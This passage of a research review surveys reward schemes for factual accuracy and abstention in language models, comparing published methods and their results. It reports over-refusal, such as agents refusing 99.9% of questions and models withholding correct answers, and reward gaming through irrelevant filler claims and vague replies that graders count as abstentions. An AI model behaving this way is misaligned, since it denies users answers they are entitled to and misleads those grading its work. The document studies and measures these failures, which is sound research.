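The formula rewards this. Suppose an answer that stays on topic makes four claims about Wildes and gets two right. It earns 2/5, or 0.4, plus 0.1 if the judge prefers it. An answer with one correct claim about him and twenty correct claims about immigration law earns 21/22, or 0.95, even if the judge dislikes it. The relevance term still improved the results, presumably because it can decide between answers of similar precision, but it was not enough once w rose to 0.1.

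Amatya and colleagues call supported but irrelevant claims filler. When they retrained a model with this reward, 36% of its biographies contained filler, and biographies with more filler earned a higher average reward. The relevance term contributed only about 0.03 to an average reward near 0.3. Across all the methods that still produced long answers, 36% to 46% of biographies contained filler, which puts this reward at the bottom of that range. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that the reward increased filler, even though the reward gives credit for it.

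### Rewarding only flawless answers

Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, drop partial credit. Their Binary Retrieval-Augmented Reward, or Binary RAR, is 1 if a language model finds no contradiction between the answer and retrieved documents, and 0 if it finds any. They argue that an all-or-nothing score, unlike one with many levels, doesn't let the trained model gain reward by changing its style.

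On paper this favours short answers even more strongly than precision does. If each claim independently has a 95% chance of being true, an answer with 14 claims is flawless 49% of the time and one with 30 claims only 21% of the time. No uncertain claim is ever worth adding. What keeps the answers informative is the KL anchor, which holds the model near its starting behaviour. In one comparison, a beta of 0.001 led to brief, uninformative answers, while 0.003 preserved their quality. (The main run with Qwen3-8B did use 0.001, but training stopped if any test of general ability fell by more than 10%.)

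In biographies by Qwen3-8B, the number of claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6, but the number of correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6, so the model made about 16 fewer false claims. Its score on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, fell from 54.7 to 53.9, while the score of a model trained on VeriScore's precision fell to 42.2. That second model's reward seems not to have included the relevance term that Chen, Kulikov and colleagues found necessary, so the comparison doesn't show that an all-or-nothing reward works better than their full formula.

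Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, also reward only answers whose claims are all correct, but they train without a KL anchor. To discourage sparse answers, they deduct 0.2 from an answer that gives the bare minimum and 0.1 from one that adds a little more. A detailed answer therefore earns more on average than a minimal one only if its chance of being entirely correct is less than 20 percentage points lower.

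The next table, calculated from their averages and those of Chen, Asai and colleagues, shows what each model lost. FactScore tests models on biographies, LongFact on a wide range of subjects, and FACTS Grounding on a document in the prompt.

| Model and test | True claims before | True claims after | False claims before | False claims after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B with Binary RAR, biographies | 8.8 | 8.6 | 21.2 | 5.0 |
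| Qwen3-4B, FactScore | 4.8 | 6.1 | 11.8 | 1.9 |
| Qwen3-4B, LongFact | 20.3 | 14.3 | 2.3 | 0.4 |
| MiMo-7B, LongFact | 19.7 | 14.5 | 3.6 | 1.4 |
| MiMo-7B, FACTS Grounding | 12.1 | 5.1 | 2.1 | 0.3 |

All-or-nothing rewards worked very well where most of the model's claims were false. Where most were true, the models lost two to four true claims for each false one they avoided. In the last three rows, the training helps only readers who mind a false claim at least twice as much as they value a true one. Qwen3-4B also refused about 30% of the FactScore questions outright.

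Grading mistakes add to the pressure to leave claims out. Wang and colleagues have a language model check each claim separately. If it wrongly rejected one true claim in twenty, an answer with 14 true claims would fail about half the time. Chen, Asai and colleagues check the whole answer at once and look only for contradictions, so a claim that the documents don't mention isn't penalized, whether it is true or false.

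### The same reward for short answers

Binary RAR also applies to questions with one short answer. "I don't know" contradicts nothing, so it earns 1, the same as a correct answer. The threshold formula then gives (1 − 0) / (1 − 0), or 100%, so an ideal agent would answer only when certain. The trained model was less cautious than this, for reasons that depend on the starting model and the KL anchor.

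PopQA contains questions about facts of varying obscurity, and GPQA contains hard science questions. The shares of correct answers, and of abstentions before training, can be calculated from the other rates that Chen, Asai and colleagues report.

| Test | Correct before | Wrong before | Abstained before | Correct after | Wrong after | Abstained after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA | 20.4% | 71.2% | 8.4% | 18.0% | 26.8% | 55.2% |
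| GPQA | 48.8% | 50.0% | 1.2% | 44.2% | 28.3% | 27.5% |

On PopQA, the model made 44 fewer errors per hundred questions and gave between two and three fewer correct answers. On GPQA, it lost about one correct answer for every five errors it avoided, which is a worse ratio but would still suit most users. When the prompt required a guess, accuracy on both tests was slightly higher than before training, so the model could still produce the correct answers it had withheld.

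### A fair comparison of five methods

Each of these groups chose its own starting model, questions and graders. Amatya and colleagues rebuilt five published methods, though not Binary RAR, to see whether their gains would hold on a common test. Of the five, FLAME and FactAlign train on answers ranked or labelled for factual accuracy. KnowRL and FAITH use rewards designed for short questions, and FactGRPO is the study's name for the three-term reward of Chen, Kulikov and colleagues.

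None of the five methods' results fully reproduced in their original settings. FLAME made biographies more accurate, but its answers won only 38% of helpfulness comparisons, compared with the published 51%. FactAlign's released model was better than its starting model, but a version retrained without part of the original data was worse.

KnowRL shows how a metric can hide the effect of a reward. It gives 2 points for a correct answer, 1 for refusing and −1 for an error, so answering has a higher expected score than refusing only when the model is more than 67% likely to be right. The released model's accuracy on SimpleQA rose from 2.0% to 5.7%, close to the published gain. But this accuracy excludes refusals, which rose from 10% to 93% of the 500 questions, while the number of correct answers fell from nine to two. Refusing is the best policy under this scale for a model that knows so little,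 but the higher accuracy does not mean that the model knows more.

To compare the methods on a common test, Amatya and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with each one. The last column combines precision with the number of supported claims, capped at 20, after removing irrelevant claims.

| Method | Claims per biography | Supported | Precision | Combined score, relevant claims only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
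| Untrained model | 27.6 | 12.0 | 35.1% | 0.325 |
| FLAME | 23.5 | 10.6 | 33.8% | 0.324 |
| FactAlign | 27.1 | 11.7 | 34.3% | 0.326 |
| KnowRL | 29.8 | 11.3 | 28.1% | 0.291 |
| FactGRPO | 25.4 | 10.1 | 34.2% | 0.342 |
| FAITH | 0.6 | 0.4 | 37.4% | 0.036 |

FactGRPO's gain of 0.017 in the last column is the only meaningful improvement that reached statistical significance, but its score on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, fell by 18 percentage points. FAITH has the highest precision because it usually answers in a word or two. Its reward accepts a fragment of the reference answer, which could encourage such short answers, but the more likely cause is the short answers it is trained to imitate before reinforcement learning. Biographies had already shrunk from 274 words to 3 at that stage.

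Format also affected the rewards. When Amatya and colleagues scored every model's answers with every method's reward, the FactGRPO reward scored its own model's answers highest only because all the others failed its format check. KnowRL's reward for long answers depended on tags that the model never wrote and on a Wikipedia search that could not work because it used whole questions as page titles.

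These results count against the published claims, but less so for FactGRPO, because its rerun used 11% of the original training steps and adjusted only a small set of added parameters. Luo and colleagues also retrained models with the two main rewards, and their results depended on the starting model. On a score that combines precision and detail, Llama-3.1-8B gained more than six points with either the three-term reward or Binary RAR, while Qwen3-8B hardly changed with either.

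The grader, VeriScore, also raises doubts. Two members of Amatya's team checked 300 claims by hand. Where they agreed, VeriScore was right about 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected. A reward based on it would therefore penalize many true claims. Replacing web search with the subject's Wikipedia article lowered precision by about 20 points, a bigger change than any long-answer method produced.

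### Marking the doubtful steps

Luo and colleagues use calibration-aware generation instead of a reward for the whole answer. The model labels each step of its reasoning as reliable or unreliable, then writes an answer based on the reliable steps. It can still explore a doubtful idea without including it in the answer.

The model learns this by imitation. VeriScore measures the share of supported claims in each step of a sample response, and a step counts as reliable if its share is above a cut-off. GPT-5 then rewrites the final answer to remove or soften whatever came from unreliable steps. In a sample of 1,000 answers, the rewriting raised the factual score from 68% to 80%. Smaller models get a second round of training, in which a larger model that has already learned the method corrects their responses. The table gives each model's combined score for precision and detail.

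| Model | Untrained | Three-term reward | Binary RAR | Calibration-aware generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 65.6 | 65.2 | 65.8 | 70.6 |
| Qwen3-14B | 67.5 | 69.2 | 68.5 | 73.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.5 | 68.0 | 68.1 | 71.8 |

For the Qwen models, final answers became 56–63% shorter, while the reasoning shrank by at most 13%. The labels seem to control what the model includes. When Luo and colleagues changed unreliable labels to reliable ones, the answers became longer, and the reverse change made them shorter.

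The cut-off serves the same purpose as the error penalty, but it gives the developer less control than the threshold formula suggests. If a step contains a single claim, the supported share is either 0 or 1, and every cut-off between them produces the same label. A model that learns to write the more likely label will keep any claim with more than a 50% chance of being true, whatever threshold the developer intended. Luo and colleagues chose the cut-off that gave the best results rather than deriving it from the harm of an error.

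## Whether models learn their limits or only refuse more

A model trained with an error penalty usually gives fewer wrong answers. A lower error count doesn't show whether the model has learned to decline the questions it would get wrong or just declines more questions of every kind.

In an invented example, two models would each get 60 out of 100 questions right if they had to answer them all. When they can abstain, each gives 10 wrong answers.

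| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 54 | 15 |
| Wrong answers | 10 | 10 |
| Abstentions | 36 | 75 |
| Coverage | 64% | 25% |
| Accuracy when answering | 84% | 60% |
| Would-be errors declined | 30 of 40 (75%) | 30 of 40 (75%) |
| Would-be correct answers declined (over-refusal) | 6 of 60 (10%) | 45 of 60 (75%) |

Model B does no better than if it declined questions at random. It declines three quarters of the questions it would get wrong and three quarters of those it would get right, so its accuracy on the questions it answers is 60%, the same as if it answered every question.

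None of these measures is enough alone. Low coverage may be appropriate for a weak model, and a model may have high accuracy when answering because it answered only a few easy questions. A model that never abstains has zero over-refusal. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) reports that search agents trained from scratch with a reward of only 0.05 for refusing ended up refusing 99.9% of the time. Those agents made almost no errors, but their refusals gave no information about what they knew.

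### Asking for a guess after each abstention

Measuring over-refusal requires finding out what the model would have answered. In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) let each model answer or abstain, then asked for its best guess whenever it had abstained. Their score is the share of would-be errors that the model withheld minus the share of would-be correct answers that it withheld. A model that withholds every error and no correct answers scores 100 points, and one that abstains at random scores about zero. Model A above would score 65 and Model B would score 0.

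I-CALM changes only the prompt. The model is told to state its confidence with each answer, and that a correct answer scores 1, an error −1 and "I don't know" 0.4. The prompt also includes five principles, such as making no assumptions without evidence. Using only questions from PopQA, Zong and colleagues compared I-CALM with a plain instruction to say "I don't know" when uncertain, and with a cut-off on stated confidence set to give the same coverage as I-CALM.

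| Model and method | Coverage | Accuracy when answering | Would-be errors withheld | Would-be correct answers withheld | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini, plain instruction | 29.0% | 78.0% | 87.7% | 53.2% | 34.5 |
| GPT-5 mini, confidence cut-off | 56.4% | 67.7% | 66.0% | 17.8% | 48.2 |
| GPT-5 mini, I-CALM | 56.4% | 64.5% | 63.6% | 19.2% | 44.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, plain instruction | 70.4% | 67.5% | 47.0% | 16.4% | 30.6 |
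| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, confidence cut-off | 70.6% | 67.0% | 47.6% | 14.8% | 32.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, I-CALM | 70.6% | 67.8% | 50.1% | 12.1% | 38.0 |
| Llama-3-8B, plain instruction | 0.2% | 87.9% | 100% | 99.4% | 0.6 |
| Llama-3-8B, confidence cut-off | 44.7% | 42.9% | 63.6% | 36.1% | 27.5 |
| Llama-3-8B, I-CALM | 44.7% | 48.5% | 68.5% | 19.5% | 49.0 |

The plain instruction gave Llama the highest accuracy in the table because it made the model decline nearly everything. I-CALM did much better, so the model could partly separate its good answers from its bad ones without further training. When Zong and colleagues stopped asking GPT-5 mini for its confidence, coverage fell from 56% to 25% and the difference fell from 44 points to 30. Asking for confidence seems to make the model's abstentions more selective.

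However, the models did not maximize their score under the announced payoffs. With those payoffs, answering scores more than abstaining on average only if the chance of being correct is above (0.4 + 1) / (1 + 1), or 70%. Every model's accuracy when answering under I-CALM was below 70%, so each would have scored more by always abstaining.

Zong and colleagues also tried extreme payoffs on GPT-5 mini. Increasing the penalty for an error from 1 to 100 raises the confidence needed to justify answering to about 99%, but the model abstained on 47% of the questions it would have answered wrongly, compared with 48% before. When they raised the abstention reward to 40, far more than a correct answer could earn, the model abstained on 78% of the questions it would have answered wrongly and 32% of those it would have answered correctly, although the best policy was to abstain on everything.

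### Whether models follow a stated rule

A model that knows its limits should also be able to follow a rule about when to abstain. Mohamadi and colleagues found that stating an error penalty in the prompt did not get any of 11 models to abstain on medical questions. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) separately tested whether the prompt's wording and the threshold's size change how often models abstain.

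Moon used a scoring rule from Kalai and colleagues in which a correct answer earns 1, a wrong answer 0 and an abstention t, so a model should answer only when its chance of being correct is above t. The main test covered 12 versions, from different stages of training, of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Half the prompts added the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'." The table shows average abstention rates on 500 short factual questions.

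| Prompt | No rule | t = 0.5 | t = 0.75 | t = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the added line | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| With the added line | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |

Adding the line raised abstention by about 70 points at every threshold. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 had almost no effect on abstention when the line was present and slightly reduced it when the line was absent. Moon also found that, for 13.5% of questions on average, a model declined to answer at one threshold but answered at a stricter one. This could not happen if the model compared a fixed estimate of its chance of being right with the threshold.

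The models might lack a good estimate of their chances of being correct, or they might have one and fail to compare it with the threshold. To distinguish these possibilities, Moon showed each model its own answer, stated the probability that the answer was correct, and asked whether to give it. On a scale from 0 for ignoring the threshold to 1 for following it exactly, the models averaged 0.04. Given the numbers without the question and answer, they averaged 0.18.

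Two larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, scored 0.46 and 0.31 when given the probability. But raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 changed how often they abstained on their own answers by only about 3 points. They could partly follow the rule when given an estimate, but did not apply it to their own estimates.

These results cover open models of up to 32 billion parameters, and larger models sometimes responded more to the threshold than smaller ones in the same family. Moon notes that four frontier models tested by Kalai and colleagues abstained more as the threshold rose. But at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9, even those models scored lower than they would have by always abstaining.

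Moon then tried to teach OLMo 3 7B the rule by having it imitate correct decisions at thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9. The trained model answered 31% of questions at 0.5 but only 17% at 0.3, where it should have answered more. Training another copy at four thresholds largely fixed this problem, and that copy answered 64% of questions at 0.3, 27% at 0.5 and 5% at 0.75. But when "Keep your reply to a few words" was added to the prompt, both models answered more than 90% of questions at 0.75. A model that had learned to act on its own uncertainty should not start answering nearly everything because a user wants a short reply.

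The model's choices were also no better than those of a policy based on how often other models got each question right. Moon concluded that the model had learned which questions are generally difficult rather than which ones it couldn't answer itself. Qwen2.5-7B did better, and training it on its own record gave better choices than training it on another model's, though that result comes from a single run. Moon used imitation training, so the findings don't rule out better results from reinforcement learning.

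### A trained policy against a filter

*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) compared reinforcement learning with methods that leave the answering model unchanged. All the methods started from Qwen3-14B, and their scores used the same bounded scale as He and colleagues (1 − t, −t and 0).

The trained policies learned through reinforcement learning to either answer or write "IDK". For the calibrated filter, Terven and colleagues asked the original model whether its own answer was true, converted the probability it gave to "True" into an estimated chance of being correct, and showed the answer only if that estimate was above t. The learned selector worked the same way, except that they trained the judging step on 8,000 of the model's answers. The filter and the selector judged the same answers.

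The table averages results at thresholds of 0.65 and 0.85, neither of which appeared in the policies' training. The shares of correct and wrong answers are calculated from coverage and error rates. Scores are per 100 questions, and always abstaining scores 0. The trained policy shown is the best of four variants.

| Method | TriviaQA: correct | Wrong | Score | NQ-Open: correct | Wrong | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
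| Original model, threshold in prompt | 45.3% | 34.1% | −14.12 | 14.8% | 42.3% | −27.86 |
| Trained policy | 21.5% | 6.1% | 0.91 | 5.2% | 4.9% | −2.25 |
| Calibrated filter | 15.6% | 4.6% | 2.42 | 3.9% | 6.8% | −3.08 |
| Learned selector | 26.4% | 4.5% | 4.25 | 5.4% | 4.1% | −1.20 |

The selector did better than the filter on both sets of questions. On TriviaQA, it gave as many wrong answers as the filter but 11 more correct answers per hundred questions. Both methods judged the same answers, so the filter must have over-refused much more, withholding the extra correct answers that the selector gave.

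The filter also scored higher than every trained policy on TriviaQA, although the best policy gave about four more correct answers for each extra error. The filter scored higher because it responded to the threshold. It answered 40% of questions at a threshold of 0.65 and almost none at 0.85, while the share the policy answered fell by only 2 percentage points. A policy trained with a fixed penalty responded just as much to the number in the prompt, so making the reward depend on that number did not visibly change how strongly the policy followed it.

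On NQ-Open, a set of questions from real web searches, the trained policy did better than the filter, but always abstaining did best. At a threshold of 0.85, 66% of the selector's answers on this set were correct.

The comparison was uneven, because each policy trained on 504 questions and each selector on 2,000. Differences between the policies also varied from one training run to the next. Terven and colleagues don't claim that reinforcement learning can't teach abstention. Mohamadi and colleagues had found the opposite ranking on mathematics, where models trained for one high penalty did better than a model that stated its confidence. The selector was faster to train, though. Its three training runs took under two hours in total, while the 12 policy runs took almost 24.

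### Questions with no answer

All the questions in those three comparisons have answers, but other experiments use questions that can't be answered because a necessary number is missing or the premise is false. A model can often detect such a flaw from the question alone, whereas it has to assess its own memory to recognize that it can't recall someone's birthday. Detecting flawed questions is therefore weak evidence that a model can recognize the limits of its knowledge.

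How often a model abstains can depend on how a question is flawed. Pan and colleagues found that several models abstained on 96–100% of questions to which nobody knows the answer, but on only 46–47% of questions with a false premise.

Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026), in *Abstain-R1*, wanted a model to explain what is missing as well as decline. They used these rewards, with another point for following the required format:

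| Response | Question has an answer | Question has no answer |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 1 | – |
| Wrong answer | 0 | 0 |
| "I don't know", with a correct account of what is missing | −1 | 0.3 + 0.7 = 1 |
| "I don't know", without one | −1 | 0.3 |

A second language model judged whether the explanation matched a reference. Suppose the model explains the flaw correctly 80% of the time when there is one, so that declining a flawed question earns 0.86 on average. If u is the chance that the question is flawed and q the chance of answering correctly if it isn't, declining is better when

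0.86u − (1 − u) > (1 − u)q

With q at 60%, u must be above 65%. Without the penalty for declining solvable problems, 41% would be enough. Liang and colleagues' scale rewards recognizing bad questions, but when the question is sound, it gives −1 for "I don't know" and 0 for a wrong answer. A model that recognizes a sound question but has no idea of the answer should therefore guess.

Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct was trained first on worked examples and then by reinforcement learning. About 30% of the reinforcement learning questions were unanswerable. The last column shows the refusal rate on unanswerable questions minus the refusal rate on answerable ones.

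| Version | Correct on answerable questions | Refused, answerable | Refused, unanswerable | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 48.8% | 18.8% | 9.4% | −9.4 |
| Worked examples only | 55.4% | 17.3% | 51.9% | 34.6 |
| Full training, no penalty for declining solvable problems | 46.1% | 36.2% | 82.4% | 46.2 |
| Full training, penalty of 0.5 | 57.1% | 22.8% | 63.9% | 41.1 |
| Full training, penalty of 1 | 57.2% | 20.4% | 68.1% | 47.7 |

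Training clearly taught the model something about which questions are unanswerable, because the untrained model refused answerable questions twice as often as unanswerable ones. Within the last three rows, the penalty affected how often the model refused much more than how well it distinguished the two kinds of question. With the full penalty, the share of unanswerable questions on which it both declined and correctly explained the problem rose from 0.6% to 55.1%. A correct explanation is better evidence of understanding than a bare refusal, because a model can't easily name the missing fact by accident.

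*When Silence Is Golden* (Zhou, Jin and colleagues, 2026) studies questions about who held a position or was in a relationship at a particular time. When asked who was married to the actress Anna Karina from 1966 to 1967, GPT-4o named Pierre Fabre, although she had no husband in those years. The reward was 1 for correctly replying "No Answer" and up to 2 for a correct answer, with half of that for an exact match and half for overlap in wording. Everything else earned 0, apart from 0.5 for the right format.

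After reinforcement learning, a model with 1.5 billion parameters matched the exact answer more often than GPT-4o. It also declined more of the unanswerable questions in the easier half of the test than a model trained only on reference answers. In the harder half, it declined far fewer and gave speculative answers.

The mix of training questions strongly affected how often the model abstained. With 12.4% of the easy questions unanswerable, the model largely ignored the option to abstain. With 50%, it always abstained. A model that can't tell which questions are answerable would behave in much the same way. If 12.4% have no answer, always abstaining earns 0.124 on average. Always answering earns more if the model gets an exact match on more than about 7% of the others, since each match earns 2. If half have no answer, that threshold rises to 50% (ignoring partial credit).

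### Abstaining on new subjects

A model that has learned to recognize when it is uncertain should be able to do so in any subject. Zhou and colleagues tested this on SQuAD, a set of questions about short passages that includes 1,531 unanswerable ones. Their small model had learned to abstain through reinforcement learning on the easy questions about time, but afterward it almost never abstained on SQuAD. Its correct refusals fell from 1,266 before any training to 11, and its wrongful refusals fell from 1,047 to 4.

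Rajapakse and de Rijke (2026), in *Reward Shaping for Robust Refusal in Small Language Models*, found the reverse problem. They trained Llama-3.2-3B to answer from supplied documents and refuse when the documents lacked the evidence. Correct responses earned a bonus, and incorrect ones received a penalty of the same size. One version also rewarded reasoning that a ranking model scored as more relevant to the question than any single document. All the training questions came from BeerQA, a dataset whose questions require combining facts from several Wikipedia passages.

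Correct refusals rose from 63% to 95% without the relevance reward and to 90% with it, averaged over four test sets. The next table shows refusals when the documents did contain the evidence.

| Test | Before training | Without relevance reward | With relevance reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeerQA | 7.5% | 11.4% | 8.8% |
| BioASQ | 12.3% | 27.4% | 18.0% |
| PubMedQA | 10.8% | 40.6% | 31.6% |
| StrategyQA | 9.2% | 64.2% | 54.6% |

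Wrongful refusals rose only slightly on the training subject and much more elsewhere. StrategyQA's yes-or-no questions often require an unstated step of reasoning, and the model seems to have treated that step as missing evidence.

These refusals did less harm than a reader might expect from the percentages. With the relevance reward, the share of correct answers on StrategyQA was 35% both before and after training, so on balance the extra refusals replaced responses that were wrong or badly formatted. Some other figures are hard to interpret. When irrelevant documents accompanied the evidence, for example, the published rates of refusal and correct answers on StrategyQA add up to about 120%.

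Liang and colleagues had more success. On two benchmarks they hadn't used in training, refusals of unanswerable questions rose from 30% to 40% and from 82% to 91%. Wrongful refusals rose only from 15% to 17% on the first benchmark, and they didn't report them for the second. The ability to spot a flawed question may transfer more easily than the ability to estimate one's own knowledge.

Filters also work poorly on new subjects. Moon used TriviaQA to convert models' judgements of their own answers into probabilities, then applied the same conversion to PopQA. At a threshold of 0.75, the filter let through answers to 29% of the questions and scored lower than abstaining on every question would have. When calibrated on PopQA and tested on TriviaQA, the filter was too cautious. A developer can correct a filter with a few hundred graded examples from the new subject, whereas correcting a trained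 policy takes more training.

### When vague wording pays

A model can also reduce its errors by giving answers too vague to be wrong. Asked when a treaty was signed, it might reply that negotiations continued for several years and ended in a settlement. Under a ternary reward, this reply scores 0 if the grader treats it as an abstention. If the grader sometimes accepts such replies as correct, the model can earn a higher reward by being vague than by abstaining.

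Let v be the chance that the grader accepts a vague reply, and suppose it otherwise counts the reply as an abstention. A vague reply then earns v on average, with no risk of a penalty. With lambda at 3, a direct answer that has an 80% chance of being right earns 0.2 on average, so a vague reply earns more if the grader accepts it more than one time in five. When the chance of being right is below the 75% threshold, a vague reply with any positive v earns more on average than either a direct answer or an honest "I don't know".

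Moon's study suggests that this could happen. When models received the scoring rule without the added line, the grader counted 20% of replies as abstentions, but in more than a third of those the first sentence didn't decline to answer. For three of the four model families, nearly all the abstentions were of this kind. The grader agreed with checked labels on 97% of a random sample, so it was probably right that these replies made no real attempt. But a reward for abstaining would reinforce them along with plain admissions of ignorance, even though the two look different to the user.

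Gao and colleagues deal with this by accepting only abstentions that contain a phrase such as "I don't know". Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *GRACE*, reward a disclaimer only when it is true. They train a model to answer from documents, and remove the necessary evidence from half the examples. The model must either quote its evidence or mark the evidence as insufficient. Correct formatting earns 0.5 and the right choice between the two earns another 1. The model can earn more for its quotation and answer only when the evidence was present.

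A model that attaches the disclaimer to every answer earns 1.5 on half the examples and 0.5 on the other half, for an average of 1. A model that always claims sufficient evidence also earns 1, plus any reward for its quotations and answers, so always adding the disclaimer is the worse strategy. After a disclaimer, the model may still offer a tentative answer from memory, which doesn't affect the reward. The method works because the developer knows which documents are missing, but no one can check in the same way whether a fact is missing from the model's memory.

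### Honest wording and what lies behind it

Honesty in people usually means that their statements match their beliefs, but a reward for abstaining depends only on what the model says. The model gets the same reward whether it detected its own uncertainty, recognized a type of question that had been penalized before, or made a lucky choice.

A model's responses can change a great deal while its stored knowledge stays the same. Zong and colleagues cut Llama's coverage from 96% to 0.2% with a plain instruction, without changing its parameters. The model trained with Binary RAR had also retained the answers it withheld, since it could still give them when it had to guess.

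A model can also contain information about whether its answers are correct without that information affecting what it says. Before any training, Qwen3-14B's judgements of its own TriviaQA answers separated right from wrong fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.78. When told the threshold and allowed to abstain, the same model still answered 79% of the questions and got 43% of those answers wrong. Reinforcement learning might teach a model to use this information, which would be a real gain in honesty, but it might also teach the model to say "I don't know" in place of answers that its own judgement would have supported.

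To test whether a model has learned its limits or only refuses more, researchers could train several copies of it with different error penalties and require a guess after every abstention. They would then compare the questions each copy chose to answer with the same number chosen by the model's confidence before this training, by how often other models get them right, or at random. The most informative questions are those that this model gets wrong and similar models get right, or that it gets right and they get wrong. A model that has learned only which questions are hard for models in general will do badly on both kinds. The test would need questions on subjects absent from training, several wordings of each prompt and human grading of vague replies.

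A further test would be to teach the trained model new facts without giving it practice in answering or abstaining. If its abstentions depend on what it knows, it should start answering questions about those facts and keep declining similar questions about facts it has never seen.

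## Choosing the numbers and combining them

A developer can set the numbers in a reward scale by estimating how much harm an error does, by trying several scales and keeping the one that works best, or by fitting the scale to people's judgements. The method affects who can challenge the numbers. A doctor or a customer can dispute the estimate of harm behind a penalty of 3, but if the developer found that penalty by trying several scales, there may be no reasoning behind it to dispute.

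### Pricing an error

Suppose an employee asks a company's assistant about a tax rule. A correct answer saves ten minutes compared with asking a colleague, and a wrong one wastes thirty. "I don't know" sends the employee to the colleague, so it neither saves nor wastes time. Lambda is then 3, and the assistant should answer when it is more than 75% likely to be right.

The value of abstaining depends on what happens next. Davidov, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Quit*, treat the abstention reward as the usefulness of the fallback, such as a human expert or a more capable model. If the question goes to a stronger model that is right with probability s and costs k to run, the first model should answer when

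q > s − k / (1 + lambda)

With s at 90% and k at 0.2, the threshold is 85% when lambda is 3 and 88% when lambda is 9. The error penalty has little effect here because it also applies to the stronger model's errors.

Costs can be expressed in money instead of minutes. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, suggest doing this for every outcome of a drive, so that the outcomes can be added without arbitrary weights. The risk of death can be priced too. In 2020 the US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million when assessing small reductions in risk. A developer could price medical errors the same way, but would need to know how often a wrong answer leads to harm. Someone must also decide whose costs to count. Knox and colleagues list passengers, pedestrians, manufacturers and regulators among the people with a stake in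 a car's reward function. A chatbot's errors can likewise affect people who never used it, such as patients whose nurse used it.

### Which gambles a scale treats as equal

Knox and colleagues also propose eight checks for a reward function, and the one that carries over most directly concerns risk. Take three outcomes, from worst to best, and find the probability p at which the middle one is worth the same as a gamble between the other two:

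middle = p × best + (1 − p) × worst

When the three outcomes are a wrong answer, an abstention and a correct answer, p is the answering threshold. For a car, the corresponding outcomes are crashing halfway, staying parked and arriving safely.

They applied the check to nine published reward functions for driving. Seven gave a higher reward for crashing halfway than for staying parked. None of the nine required the car to drive more safely than a drunk 16- or 17-year-old, although one was meant for a racing game. Even the strictest allowed a crash rate 2,000 times their estimate for such drivers.

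A large crash penalty could teach a car that still drives badly never to move, much as a language model can learn to refuse everything. Knox and colleagues write that the designer can start with a smaller penalty and raise it to its true value as the driving improves, instead of keeping it low throughout training.

Another of their checks is whether a reward measures an outcome or a way of achieving it. At least 13 of the 19 papers they surveyed rewarded ways of driving. One penalized changing lanes, which would discourage a car from moving away from an erratic driver. They also advise looking for outcomes that the reward leaves out or counts twice.

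*A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) objects that people must do these checks by hand, which is impractical in a domain as complex as driving. The objection is weaker for a scale with four or five entries, since a developer can list every kind of response it covers. It applies more to long answers, which give a model many more ways to earn reward.

### Tuning by trial

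Eight of the driving papers' research teams told Knox and colleagues how they had designed their rewards, and all eight had adjusted them by trial and error until the car drove acceptably. Numbers chosen this way may suit only the algorithm and length of training used in the trials. The same risk applies to language models, since the same error penalty produced abstention rates from 6% to 78% in different experiments.

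Trying several values of lambda is safer if the developer first fixes a separate measure of success. In the tax example, the measure would deduct 3 for each error, and the developer would keep the model that scored highest on it, even if that model was trained with a penalty of 2 or 5. The danger is in changing the measure itself until the results look good. Knox and colleagues accept changing it only when the designer has learned, by observing a model's behaviour, something new about what the task requires.

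### Fitting weights to rankings

OpenAI fitted its reward weights instead of setting them by hand when it trained models to refuse unsafe requests without refusing safe ones. Although these refusals concern harm rather than uncertainty, the developer still has to decide how much each fault should count.

In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) broke a written policy into yes-or-no statements, such as "the response contains a short apology". A language model estimated the probability that each statement was true of a response. The researchers then added a weighted sum of 18 to 23 such features to the score from a reward model trained only on helpfulness.

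To find the weights, they generated four responses to each prompt. For a request the model should refuse, these were an ideal refusal, two flawed refusals and a response with forbidden content. The policy determined the ranking, and the fitting procedure minimized the average of

max(0, 1 + score of the worse response − score of the better one)

This is zero once the better response leads by at least 1. The fitting took a few minutes on a laptop. The researchers used only 518 human-labelled responses, to improve the grader's instructions, so human judgement entered mainly through the policy. Before reinforcement learning, they also measured how often a flawed response outscored the ideal one. This test takes little effort and would also work for a hand-set scale.

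In a human evaluation, the fitted rewards gave the best balance:

| Training | Responses without disallowed content | Safe requests not refused |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness data only | 93.6% | 98.1% |
| With human safety ratings | 100% | 84.7% |
| With rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% |

The first model trained on the human ratings refused every safe request in the evaluation. Only a third of the examples for safe requests included a badly rated refusal, so the reward model scored needless refusals almost as highly as helpful answers. The table shows the results after Mu and colleagues corrected the data.

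They also tried hand-set weights on a smaller model, with 1 for an ideal response, 1/3 for one with stylistic flaws, −1/3 for an unacceptable or illogical one, and −1 for disallowed content.

| Weights | Responses without disallowed content | Safe requests not refused | Refusals in the ideal style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted | 94.5% | 93.7% | 76.7% |
| Set by hand | 96.2% | 90.3% | 2.9% |
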